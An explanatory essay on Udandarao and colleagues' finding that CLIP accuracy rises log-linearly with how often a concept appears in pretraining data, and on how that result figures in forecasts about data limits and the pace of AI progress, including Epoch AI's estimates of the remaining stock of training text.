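# Vishaal Udandarao's data-frequency results as evidence in debates about the pace of AI progress

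## What Udandarao and his co-authors measured

In April 2024 eight researchers from Tübingen, Cambridge and Oxford published a study of image-text models, the AI systems that recognize or draw things named in words. They counted how often thousands of things appear in the models' training data and compared the counts with the models' scores. *No “Zero-Shot” Without Exponential Data* by Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) reported that a model's score on a thing rises by roughly the same number of points each time the number of training examples of it grows tenfold, so each further gain of that size takes ten times as much data as the one before. The result soon became part of a wider argument about whether AI progress will hit a "data wall", where a lack of new training data would slow it.

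Vishaal Udandarao, joint first author with Ameya Prabhu, is a doctoral researcher who works with Matthias Bethge at Tübingen and with Samuel Albanie at Cambridge and Google DeepMind. He describes his doctoral work as mainly characterizing and building better training datasets, and much of the 2024 paper is an audit of what five well-known datasets contain.

Developers use those datasets for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large general collection of data. They measure collections for language models in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and collections for image-text models in pairs, each an image with its caption. CLIP, a type of model OpenAI introduced in 2021, learns from pairs to match images with captions. To classify a photograph, a user gives CLIP a list of names ("tench", "goldfish" and so on), and it picks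 the name that fits the image best.

CLIP can do this without any training examples made for the test in question, so researchers call its scores "zero-shot". In their conference slides for *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues trace the term to work from around 2008, which required the training and test classes to be disjoint so that a model faced things it had never seen. When a model is trained on hundreds of millions of pairs scraped from the web, nobody knows what it has seen. To find out how far the stricter meaning still applied, they counted how often the concepts in the tests appeared in the training data.

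### How the count works

Udandarao and his co-authors first drew 4,029 concepts from 27 evaluation datasets. In the 17 classification datasets, a concept is a class name. These include the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, as well as scenes ("abbey") and actions ("brushing teeth"). Two other datasets test retrieval, where the model must find the right image for a caption or the right caption for an image, and eight contain prompts for image generators. In these ten datasets, a concept is any noun in the text, so "A man is wearing a hat" yields "man" and "hat". They dropped concepts with fewer than five test examples.

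They then searched the captions. Software reduced each caption's words to their dictionary forms and built an index listing the captions that contained each word. For a concept of several words, the authors looked up each word and kept the captions that appeared on every list.

Images have no words to index, so Udandarao and his co-authors ran a tagging model called RAM++ on every image. RAM++ takes a list of concepts and estimates the probability that each one is in the picture. In this study, each concept came with a short description written by GPT-4. They accepted a tag only if its probability was above 0.7, the strictest of the three thresholds they tried, because they preferred missing some true examples to counting false ones.

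The paper's analysis depends on concept frequency, the number of pretraining pairs in which both the image and the caption contain the concept. Requiring both is sensible because web captions often describe something other than the picture. The image and caption had no concept in common in about 5% of pairs in LAION-400M and 36% in YFCC-15M, which comes from the photo site Flickr. Udandarao and his co-authors also checked 200 random pairs per dataset by hand and got similar figures, 7% and 40.5% respectively.

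The counts cover five datasets. CC-3M has about 3 million pairs, CC-12M has 12 million, YFCC-15M has 15 million, and LAION-400M has 400 million. Udandarao and his co-authors used the fifth, LAION-Aesthetics, for the image generators. They compared these counts with the scores of 10 CLIP models and 24 generators, including many versions of Stable Diffusion. Tagging the images in LAION-400M alone took the equivalent of about 2,070 hours on one GPU machine.

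### Equal gains for tenfold increases

For a given model, the result has the form

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(frequency)

where *a* is the accuracy at a frequency of one and *b* is the number of points gained per tenfold increase. A relation like this is called log-linear. One of the smaller models shows it well, a ResNet-50 (an older type of image network) that learned from CC-3M. Its average accuracy on the classification tests was as follows.

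| Training pairs containing the concept | Average accuracy (%) | Gain over the row above (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 13.89 | – |
| 10 to 100 | 20.18 | 6.29 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 32.93 | 12.75 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 44.30 | 11.37 |

The steps are uneven, but over the whole range accuracy climbs about 30 points for three tenfold increases, so *b* is about 10. Rearranging the formula shows that a gain of Δ points takes 10^(Δ/b) times as many examples of the concept. At *b* = 10, one point takes about 26% more examples, ten points take ten times as many, and twenty points take a hundred times as many. The "exponential data" in the title refers to how the number of examples needed grows with accuracy, not to how fast datasets grow over time. Udandarao and his co-authors call this sample inefficiency, where sample efficiency is how much a model learns from a given number of examples.

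Concepts with a count of zero averaged 5.1% for the same model. Udandarao and his co-authors left these concepts out of their main plots because the search may have missed some examples, but they report that the trend holds when the concepts are included.

The pattern recurs in all 16 of the paper's main plots. It also holds when Udandarao and his co-authors change the wording of the prompts, score retrieval differently, or count concepts in images alone or captions alone. They found the same pattern in SLIP and CyCLIP, two variants of CLIP whose designers changed the training objective to improve generalization. But for models trained on CC-3M and CC-12M, accuracy dips among concepts that occur more than about 10,000 times. They hypothesize, plausibly it seems, that this is because very common words are often ambiguous ("watch", "fly", "bear") or very broad ("dog", as against a particular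 breed).

### Two controls

A concept with many training pairs is also more likely to have some that closely resemble the test images, and this resemblance, rather than frequency itself, could explain the higher accuracy. To check, Udandarao and colleagues analyzed a CLIP model trained on LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without its duplicates, after the 50 million images most similar to the test images had been removed. Accuracy fell substantially, but the log-linear trend remained. According to an appendix, the check covered only one model design and ranked images by their similarity to ImageNet's validation images alone, so near-copies of images from the other test sets may well have stayed in the training data.

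For the other control, Udandarao and his co-authors used SynthCI-30M, a dataset of 30 million pairs in which software generated both the pictures and the captions from a deliberately varied set of concepts. Accuracy again rose log-linearly with frequency, so the relation is probably not specific to web data.

The audit found that all of the datasets have a long tail, with more than two thirds of the concepts occurring at almost negligible frequencies relative to the size of the dataset. The same concepts tend to be rare in every dataset. The correlation between the concept frequencies of two datasets ranges from 0.63 (CC-3M and LAION-400M) to 0.97 (CC-12M and YFCC-15M), although their makers collected and filtered them in quite different ways. Udandarao and his co-authors conclude that the web itself has this long tail. If so, another crawl would mostly add more of what is already common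 and add rare concepts only in proportion to their current share.

Udandarao and colleagues point out in the slides that even datasets built to be balanced stay long-tailed, because one thing can have several names (sneakers and running shoes) and different things appear together (a picture of a woodpecker usually has a tree in it). They also collected a test set of 290 rare concepts, "Let It Wag!", on which CLIP models did markedly worse than on ImageNet.

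### How much weight the result can bear

Udandarao and his co-authors sorted concepts into bins by frequency, averaged the scores within each bin, removed bins with very few concepts, and computed the correlation for the resulting line. This is an accepted way to bring out a trend, but it averages away the differences between concepts of similar frequency, so the lines in the paper show less scatter than the underlying data. The bin averages can correlate strongly with frequency even if frequency is a poor guide to the score on any one concept.

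On ImageNet, how often a class appears in the training data is a rather poor guide to accuracy. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, compared frequency and accuracy class by class for 41 CLIP models and found only a weak correlation, which was weaker still for models with more training data. A search of the captions in YFCC-15M found fewer than ten matches for 29 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A CLIP model trained on that dataset still reached at least 50% accuracy on 12 of the 29. It scored 100% on one class with three matching captions, and between 0% and 82% on the classes with one. Some of these counts are surely too low, since a caption search misses some examples, but accuracy varies far too widely to support a simple rule that models don't learn rare classes.

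The two papers are consistent. When Wen and colleagues binned their own results, rare classes also did worse on average, but accuracy varied widely within each bin. So the trend in the averages is real, but accuracy on a particular concept also depends heavily on factors other than frequency.

The trend also has support that does not depend on bins. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) fitted a statistical model to individual test samples in the retrieval tasks, using the average frequency of the objects in each sample. Every fit was statistically significant, which shows that a relation exists but not that it is tight. This follow-up is hardly an independent check, because three of its authors also worked on the 2024 paper and it uses the same counting method. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues also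 caution that the method counts tangible objects reliably, but that actions and styles are harder to tag in images. The original 4,029 concepts include both actions and textures.

A bigger problem, to my mind the one that most readers of the paper skip, would be hard to fix by counting better.

Each point on the line is a different concept inside one finished model. Udandarao and his co-authors did not give a model ten times as many examples of a single concept and measure the change. The rarest concepts in the paper's list are largely bird species, aircraft models and kinds of fungus, which a model has to tell apart from near-identical neighbors, whereas an everyday object usually has fewer similar alternatives among the possible answers. Some of the slope may therefore reflect difficulty rather than frequency. The synthetic dataset has a different mix of concepts from the web's, which slightly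 weakens the link between rarity and difficulty but does not remove it.

The title of an earlier workshop version, Udandarao's *Pre-Training Concept Frequency Is Predictive of CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2024), used "is predictive of". The full paper's subtitle uses the stronger "determines", but the evidence better supports the earlier wording.

There is some small-scale experimental evidence for a causal role. Wen and colleagues took a dataset of about 450,000 image-text pairs and cut the examples of selected classes to one or none. A CLIP model trained from scratch on this dataset failed on those classes, but did far better on them when the researchers gave it the text encoder from a CLIP model pretrained at large scale. Examples clearly matter, but a model can make up for missing pairs with what another model learned elsewhere, and counts from a single dataset don't include that.

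The evidence is weaker for image generators. The main plots use an automatic score of how attractive the pictures look, which doesn't measure whether they show the right thing. Human ratings from an existing benchmark gave inconsistent trends, so Udandarao and his co-authors ran a small study. They had Stable Diffusion produce portraits of 360 public figures, chosen to span a range of frequencies, and asked six volunteers whether each portrait matched a reference photograph. The ratings rose log-linearly with how often the person's name appeared in the captions. However, nine in ten portraits had only one rater, and portraying a named person depends on memory more than most image generation does.

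### Limits that the authors state

The paper's appendix lists several open questions, and three of them matter for what others later made of the result. One is compositional generalization, the handling of new combinations of familiar concepts, such as a hat on a tractor for a model that has seen plenty of both but never together. Udandarao and his co-authors did not examine this, because they studied concepts only in isolation. That leaves a gap in what one might call the coverage reading of the paper, the view that a model does well only on what its training data contained often enough. A model that can recombine familiar parts does not need examples of every combination. Wiedemer and colleagues later studied this question for pairs and groups of objects, with results fairly favorable to CLIP.

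Udandarao and colleagues also have no theory of why the relation is log-linear. Without one, there is little basis for judging whether the line continues beyond the frequencies they observed or holds for other kinds of model, such as those that learn from text alone. The line must eventually flatten because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

Finally, they did not work out how the slope, *b*, changes as models grow, although the models in the study vary in size. Anyone who uses one of these lines to calculate how much data future progress will require has to assume that the slope stays the same in larger models, which the paper does not establish.

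## The forecasts drawn from the finding

People began to forecast from the log-linear relation in the month it was published, before anyone knew how it would behave in larger models. The best-known forecast came from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued since 1998 that neural networks cope well with cases close to their training examples and badly with those further away. In *Breaking news*, in April 2024, he used the preprint to argue that scaling (adding data, computing power and model size) will never produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

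Marcus argues that if a model is reliable only near what it has seen, its developers have to keep adding examples to cover unusual cases, and there will always be more such cases. The preprint indicates that each further gain takes ten times as many examples as the last. "Sooner or later, the exponential greed for data will exceed what is available," he writes. He concludes that AGI needs other methods that generalize better beyond their training data. He adds that current models are not literally lookup tables and do generalize to some degree, though not enough.

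Marcus's post gives no date and no estimate of how much data is left, so no single year of fast or slow progress could confirm or refute it. The preprint supports the post's claim about how much data models need to improve. For his other claim, that models have serious trouble outside the space of their examples, Marcus relies on his own earlier work. Udandarao and his co-authors left new combinations of familiar concepts out of their study.

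The claim became broader as it spread. The YouTube channel Computerphile covered the paper in a video with Mike Pound of the University of Nottingham, titled "Has Generative AI Already Peaked?" The video's description refers to "diminishing returns from larger and larger generative AI models". But the best evidence from Udandarao and his co-authors concerns CLIP, which is not a generative model, and it relates scores to the number of examples of a concept, not to the size of the model. At least one reader who summarized the paper online went further, taking it to mean that more data and computing power would bring little general reasoning, and that AGI was therefore unlikely without significant algorithmic breakthroughs.

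In 2025 Marcus told the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport that he did not hear many companies say that year's models were much more useful to them than the previous year's, despite better benchmark scores. In *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport connects this to developers' shift from larger pretraining runs, which were yielding less, to further training of finished models. Marcus's remark is his impression of a single year, and it is not evidence about whether examples of rare concepts are running short.

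### How much data the next gains would take

Nobody who made these forecasts estimated the amount of extra data, but the results in the paper's appendix allow a rough estimate. They include three CLIP models trained on the same dataset, LAION-400M. ViT-B-16 and ViT-B-32 each have about 150 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and differ mainly in how finely they divide up an image. The largest model, ViT-L-14, has about 428 million parameters.

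| Training pairs containing the concept | ViT-B-32 (%) | ViT-B-16 (%) | ViT-L-14 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None found | 47.4 | 51.8 | 60.4 |
| 1 to 10 | 46.4 | 52.1 | 58.9 |
| 10 to 100 | 50.5 | 57.1 | 62.4 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 56.0 | 61.3 | 67.6 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 65.0 | 70.7 | 76.7 |

From the second row to the last, ViT-L-14 gains 17.8 points over three tenfold increases, or about 5.9 points each. To get from 76.7% to 90% it would need another 13.3 points. At the average rate that takes

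10^(13.3/5.9) ≈ 180

times as many examples of each concept. This is an extrapolation from the published averages, and Udandarao and colleagues make no such projection. A concept with 3,000 examples would need about 540,000. If the whole dataset had to grow in proportion, 400 million pairs would become 72 billion.

The figure is a weak basis for a forecast because it comes from a straight line through three uneven steps. The multiple would be about 30 at the rate of the last tenfold increase, which brought 9 points, but more than 5,000 at the rate of the first, which brought only 3.6.

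In the top row of the table, all three models did about as well on concepts with no matching pairs as on concepts with one to ten. This is evidence against treating the relation as a law of coverage. The search may have missed examples, or the models may have inferred the names from related material. Either way, the count is a poor guide to performance on rare concepts, which make up the long tail.

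With the same data, ViT-L-14 beats ViT-B-32 by about 12 points in every row of the table where the search found examples. Each tenfold increase in examples adds about 6 points, so the better network matched the gain from a hundredfold increase. The slopes for the three models are nearly the same (6.2, 6.2 and 5.9 points), so in this small group a larger model raises the whole line without making it steeper, though three models are too few to establish how the slope changes with size. The 180-fold figure is the increase in examples needed to reach 90% with the network held fixed, but developers have never relied on adding data alone.

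### Ord's argument from cost

The philosopher Toby Ord raised a similar worry in his essay *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), which is about language models and computing power. The essay does not use the concept counts, so it does not support the claim that rare concepts hold models back. It does show that poor returns to extra resources are not limited to CLIP.

One of Ord's examples is a chart that OpenAI released with its o1 model. The model's accuracy on hard school mathematics problems rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Udandarao's plots have the same shape. Ord compares this pattern with brute force, the method of trying every possible answer, where the compute required also grows exponentially.

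His other main example has a different mathematical form. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published "scaling laws" relating a language model's test loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, to the resources that went into it. Ord defines accuracy, *a*, as one divided by the loss, and rewrites the laws as

compute = k × a²⁰  and  data = k′ × a¹¹

where *k* and *k′* are constants. Halving the loss doubles *a*, which takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute, and 2¹¹, or about 2,000, times the data. These are power laws. Costs under a power law grow more slowly than under a log-linear relation, but with exponents this high Ord thinks the difference offers little comfort. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice, he said that developers had already halved the error once at that price, that another halving would take a million times more compute again,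 and that at the one after that "probably it's game over".

How poor a return this is depends on the value of a given gain, which the formulas don't measure. Ord accepts this point. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and each was noticeably better. According to the essay in Forethought, a model's practical and financial value may rise much faster than its test scores, in which case a company could sensibly keep paying, and scaling might also bring AI to the point where it can improve itself. Ord concludes that progress has been impressive per year but not per unit of resources.

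### Why progress can stay steady

The opposing forecast accepts the same curve and adds time to it. If a score follows a + b × log₁₀(input), and the input grows by a factor of *g* every year, then the score rises each year by

b × log₁₀(g)

which is the same number of points every year. Exponential costs slow progress only when the inputs stop growing exponentially.

For years, training compute grew about fourfold annually, according to estimates from the research group Epoch AI that Ord uses in his essay. Better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, so "effective compute" grew about twelvefold a year. Ord objects that better algorithms reduce the compute needed without changing the shape of the curve relating compute to performance. He is right about the shape, but the reduction still matters a great deal for the pace of progress, and by his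 own estimate it accounts for about 40% of the growth in effective compute.

The effect on the extrapolation above is large. If the number of examples of each concept grew fourfold a year, a 180-fold increase would take less than four years. At 2.5-fold growth it would take nearly six, and at twofold about seven and a half. These figures are illustrations, because the number of examples of a concept does not grow in step with compute. Developers use part of any extra compute to train larger models, and more compute does not lead people to photograph a rare bird more often.

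People who expect AGI by about 2030 mostly grant that each step costs far more than the last, but argue that companies can afford several more. They also point to gains from sources other than pretraining. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Another is inference scaling, which uses more compute each time the model runs so that it can reason for longer. For problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming, a model can generate its own training material, so the supply depends more on compute than on the web.

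Ord replies that no exponential growth in inputs can last. He made this argument in February 2026 in an online question-and-answer session, Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026). He thinks that adding compute is already becoming less effective at improving pretraining, partly for lack of high-quality text, and that the same will soon be true of reinforcement learning and inference scaling. He expects the boost that scaling has given AI progress since 2020 to become about half as important. He predicted perhaps a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

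Ord's forecast is more careful than the slogan that AI has peaked, and unlike Marcus's, it has a date, which has not yet arrived. Ord does not rule out new methods that revive scaling, and says the long-run trend might be a series of S-curves, each taking over as the one before flattens. He is neutral on whether the pretraining scaling laws will continue to hold. Even if they do, progress could slow because nobody can pay for the next million-fold increase.

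In the same thread, Ben West brought up a post in which OpenAI showed its compute and revenue both roughly tripling each year. OpenAI presented compute as the cause, since stronger models bring in customers, whose money buys more compute. If that is right, exponential spending on compute pays for itself. Ord doubted it. He argued that revenue rising in exact proportion to compute would be a remarkable coincidence, given how many messy steps lie between the two, and that revenue more likely determines how much compute OpenAI can afford. His explanation seems more natural, but it does not refute the optimists, since revenue that grows for any reason can still fund more compute.

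The two camps are closer than their headlines suggest. People who forecast AGI by 2030 usually also expect money, electricity and chip production to limit growth from around the end of the decade. The camps disagree about whether AI will become good enough before then, especially at AI research, to keep progress going once these inputs grow more slowly.

### What Udandarao recommends

Udandarao and his co-authors forecast neither outcome, and they give no date for a slowdown or limit on what AI can do. Their most pessimistic statement, in the abstract, is that the key to zero-shot generalization under large-scale training "remains to be found". In an appendix, they add that they believe the data inefficiency should hold for any vision-language model, whatever its architecture or training objective. They do not extend this strong claim beyond models of images and text.

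Their practical advice is to stop relying on bigger crawls, and they suggest some alternatives without testing them:

- A language model could supply descriptions of rare things, so that an image model can recognize a bird by its markings as well as its name.
- Developers could present the training data in a deliberate order instead of at random.
- Software could generate images of whatever the web lacks.

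*The NeurIPS 2024 Preshow*, an interview that the visual-data company Voxel51 published in December 2024, reports the same outlook, mostly in paraphrase. It describes Udandarao as recommending creative curation, including retrieval and balanced datasets, and advises curators to sample rare concepts more often or common ones less. (One sentence in it reverses the finding, with frequency "exponentially" boosting performance.) The advice fits someone who thinks developers are using data badly, rather than someone who thinks progress is about to stop.

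Some results in "No 'Zero-Shot' Without Exponential Data" suggest that choosing data well did more for rare concepts than collecting several times as much. The paper reports scores on "Let It Wag!", its rare-concept test, for ViT-L-14 models trained on different datasets. The model trained on LAION-400M scored 46.6%, and the one trained on LAION-2B, which is about five times as large, scored 51.0%. The model trained on MetaCLIP-400M, which is similar in size to LAION-400M but was rebalanced across concepts, scored 52.8%. A model trained on DataComp, another curated collection, scored 63.0%. The comparison is not controlled, since the training runs may have differed in other ways.

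### What the slowdown forecast has to assume

Ord's forecast assumes only that spending on compute cannot keep multiplying and that no new method will arrive in time. The forecast people drew from Udandarao's paper depends on more assumptions, and the paper establishes only some of them.

- *The relation holds for frontier models*, the most capable of their day. The models behind the main CLIP plots learned from at most 400 million pairs, and none was a general-purpose language model. The authors do cite earlier work that found frequency effects in language models, on factual questions and on arithmetic, so the assumption is reasonable, but the slope could be quite different.
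- *Examples of a concept become more frequent only when developers collect more web data.* The MetaCLIP result counts against this, and so would useful synthetic data.
- *The supply of that data is finite, and close enough to exhaustion to matter.* Every supply is finite. A forecast about the pace of progress needs an estimate of when this one runs short, and the paper contains none.
- *Accuracy on concepts stands for general capability.* The scores measure whether a model can match a picture to "Kentucky warbler" or find the right caption for a photograph. To get from there to AGI, one has to assume that planning, programming and mathematical reasoning also improve only as fast as examples of each case accumulate. Marcus believes something close to this, but he believed it long before the paper appeared.

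## Will training data run out?

Epoch AI estimates the usable stock of publicly posted, human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, *Will we run out of data?*, 2024). If trends continue, Epoch expects developers to be training language models on the full stock at some point between 2026 and 2032.

### Where the 300 trillion comes from

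Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of text on the web from the size of Google's index, which they put at 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token is about four bytes, so the index holds about 440 trillion tokens. Their median estimate, which accounts for the wide uncertainty in each of these numbers, is 510 trillion.

Much of that text is useless for training. Earlier filtering experiments suggest that developers can keep between 10% and 40% of it once duplicates are removed. A model can also learn from the same text several times. The estimate caps the value of repetition at five times that of the original text, because a larger benefit would take an impractical number of passes. If developers keep a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens and repetition triples their value, the result is equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens, though only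 about 100 trillion are distinct text.

In 2024 the largest datasets with published sizes had 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and datasets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a 10-trillion-token dataset would reach 300 trillion tokens in just under four years, which agrees with the forecast's median date of 2028.

Training data would run out sooner if developers "overtrain", which means training a smaller model on more data than would make the best use of the compute. They might do this because smaller models are cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that fivefold overtraining would exhaust the stock of data by 2027 and hundredfold overtraining by 2025.

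In 2022, Epoch AI forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Two years later, it moved the date to 2028 because people had learned to use the existing web better. Other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages can be better training data than hand-picked collections, and that models can usefully train on the same text more than once.

### Where the forecast stands in late 2026

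The forecast period for training data running out has begun, but published figures don't show whether the stock is nearly gone. In a 2026 summary of its research, Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's AI company, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, the unit of training compute). In the 2024 forecast, developers use up the stock when training runs reach about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times more. Compute for leading language models grows about fivefold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes just under three years.

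That comparison assumes no overtraining. The usual rule for making the best use of compute is

tokens = √(20 × FLOP ÷ 6)

which gives about 41 trillion tokens for a run of Grok 4's size, if all the compute goes into pretraining. Overtraining a model a hundredfold takes ten times the data for the same compute, or about 410 trillion tokens, which is more than the whole estimated stock. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained. Developers rarely disclose their datasets, so an outsider can defend either answer. Reinforcement learning also takes a share of the compute and needs much less human text.

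Epoch AI's estimates of dataset growth also vary. Its September 2025 report *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, estimates that language datasets grow 2.7-fold a year, while an undated trends page from Epoch puts the rate at 3.7-fold. A tenfold increase takes about 2.3 years at the lower rate and 1.8 at the higher.

The larger change since 2024 is in what Epoch expects from other kinds of data. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the web's images at 300 trillion tokens and its video at 1,350 trillion, and thought this too little to prevent a bottleneck. In the 2025 report, Epoch AI thinks that images, video and audio might enlarge the public stock tenfold or more. The difference seems to come mostly from assumptions about how many tokens a picture is worth, and the benefit depends on models learning as much of value from pictures as from text. Epoch now thinks that human text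 may run out before 2030 but that data as a whole will not, provided that either these sources or synthetic data (material that models generate) prove useful enough.

Private messages and closed social platforms are another possible source. They would at most roughly triple the raw stock, which by the 2024 estimate would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, and using them would seriously compromise privacy. Developers could also keep enlarging their models on a fixed dataset. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could allow up to another hundredfold increase in compute before the gains level off.

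Some prominent people have made stronger claims. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference in December 2024 that pretraining as we know it would end because "we have but one internet" (quoted in Tramel 2026). Elon Musk has claimed that all human data for AI training "has been exhausted", according to OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data*, which disputes this framing. Sutskever's remark fits Epoch's numbers, since the web grows far more slowly than compute. Musk's claim could be right only if "all human data" means good public text and developers overtrain heavily.

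### Total text and examples per concept

Epoch's estimate is about the total amount of text. Udandarao and his co-authors counted examples of each concept in image-caption pairs. To see how the two fit together, suppose that a dataset has *N* pairs and that a concept appears in a share *s* of them, so that its frequency is *s × N*. If the log-linear relation holds as a rule for adding data, which the paper does not establish, then new data raises accuracy on the concept by

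b × log₁₀(N₂/N₁) + b × log₁₀(s₂/s₁)

points, where 1 marks the old dataset and 2 the new one. A dataset can grow only as far as the supply allows. The share of a concept can rise even when the dataset doesn't grow at all.

Neither result implies the other. Even if text lasted another century, a rare warbler would still be rare in every crawl. Developers could also use up the web next year and already have plenty of examples of everything their customers ask about. Together, the results suggest a limit on progress only if new data repeats the old mix of concepts. That's a fair assumption about another web crawl, because concept frequencies are highly correlated across datasets, but a poor one about data chosen or made for a purpose.

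The total number of images is probably not the constraint. At about 30 tokens per image, the conversion Epoch used in 2024, 300 trillion tokens is equivalent to around 10 trillion images on the web. The 180-fold extrapolation for CLIP came to 72 billion image-text pairs, less than 1% of that number. Many of those images surely lack a usable caption or duplicate one another, but enough would remain even if most had to be discarded.

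### Collecting rare examples on purpose

The rare-concept test shows how much the mix of training data matters. Udandarao and colleagues built it from the 290 least frequent concepts across their datasets, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Giving each concept 10,000 training pairs would take at most 2.9 million pairs, or about 0.7% of LAION-400M.

This is a hundredfold increase for a concept that starts with 100 examples, and would add perhaps 12 points at the slope of the largest CLIP model trained on that dataset. Getting the same increase by crawling more of the web, with concepts in the same proportions as before, would take 40 billion pairs, nearly 14,000 times as many.

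Some of the examples certainly exist. To make the test, Udandarao and his co-authors downloaded about 130,000 images of these concepts from the web, about 450 per concept, and checked the labels by hand. Finding twenty times as many pictures of wormsnakes would be harder, but a developer with a large budget could pay people to take them.

One objection to collecting more examples of rare concepts is that it works only for concepts someone can name and find examples of. Marcus generally argues that there will always be more unusual cases, and no list made in advance contains the ones nobody thought of. The amount of data needed also grows with the list. At 10,000 image-text pairs per concept, 40,000 concepts would need as many pairs as LAION-400M has in total, unless the same images were used for several concepts. Covering combinations of concepts would take even more data, since the 4,029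 concepts in the original study already make about 8 million two-concept combinations.

Developers of language models do something similar once they have found a weakness. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* describes how they can often close the gap by generating and filtering data. The danger it describes is that, because developers find gaps with benchmarks, they may end up with data that resembles the benchmark and a model that does worse than expected in ordinary use. Targeted collection is a good way to fill known gaps, and the 290 rare concepts are an easy case because the researchers had already listed them.

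### Learning more from the same data

If the supply of data is fixed, developers can still try to improve sample efficiency. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested how much it can improve when compute is unlimited. They trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text and measured each model's loss on held-out text.

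With the usual settings, extra compute soon stopped helping. Repeating the text lowered the loss at first, but after too many passes the models overfitted, matching the training text more closely while getting worse on new text. Making the model bigger also led to overfitting, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million.

Kim and colleagues got around this in two ways. They used much stronger weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters toward zero during training and so discourages memorization. The best value for their larger models was about 30 times the standard one. They also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling.

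| Method | Lowest loss (estimated limit for the last two) | Data multiplier at that limit | Data multiplier for the best models actually trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Stronger weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| Weight decay and ensembling | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 |

The data multiplier is how many times as much text the standard method would need to do equally well. The multiplier of 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models, while the multiplier of 3.75 comes from five real models of 1.4 billion parameters each.

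The standard method in this comparison already repeats the text as often as is useful, so these gains would add to the gain from repetition already counted in the 300-trillion-token estimate. If the 3.75-fold gain carried over to the whole web, it would be like having about 1,100 trillion tokens. With the amount of data used for training growing 2.7-fold a year, that would delay running out by only roughly 16 months.

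This is also a large extrapolation. The largest dataset in the study had 1.6 billion tokens, while Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model, was trained on about 15 trillion. The five models together have 35 parameters for every token of text, whereas the usual rule is one parameter for every 20 tokens. At that ratio, 100 trillion tokens would require a total of 3,500 trillion parameters, which nobody can train. However, Kim and colleagues found similar gains at every dataset size they tried, and they could compress much of an ensemble's benefit into one small model, though they had to train the ensemble first.

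Synthetic text also helped. Researchers had a 300-million-parameter model write new text, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a fresh model of the same size on the mixture. The new model clearly outperformed the one that wrote the text. The synthetic text added no outside facts, so the gain must have come from learning the same material better. This is encouraging for sample efficiency, but the method can't help with a concept that the original text never mentions.

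The study's most striking result is a 17.5-fold saving in data, from mathematics. Kim and colleagues further trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three tests, against 39.2% for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the 73-billion-token run used another team's original settings. Better settings and repetition alone raised the score of a single model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%.

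Most of these gains depend on having spare compute and on future methods being at least as good. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* relies on a larger assumption, that AI that is superhuman at AI research would invent a learning algorithm at least as sample-efficient as people, and that a few months of messy data would then be enough. People show that such learning is possible, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. But Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, made a good objection in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. AI research itself takes skills that people learn through experience and seldom write down, so a shortage of data could delay the invention of the algorithm that is supposed to end the shortage.

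### Choosing data better

In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues expected little benefit from selecting data more carefully. In one experiment they cite, selection helped less than tripling the dataset, and in another it helped about as much as adding 20% more data. Later results are more encouraging.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* tested combinations of public model recipes and public datasets, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, by training small models. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold over the period, compared with 3.7-fold for better model design. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, one fifty-millionth of Grok 4's compute, and the paper suggests that careful data selection may matter less for big models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. Most of the datasets were also selected from the same web crawl, and the paper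 notes that repeated selection can improve a fixed collection only up to a limit.

Anson Ho reaches a similar view from other evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He thinks better data, including synthetic data, may account for most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress, but he isn't sure the numbers are consistent with this.

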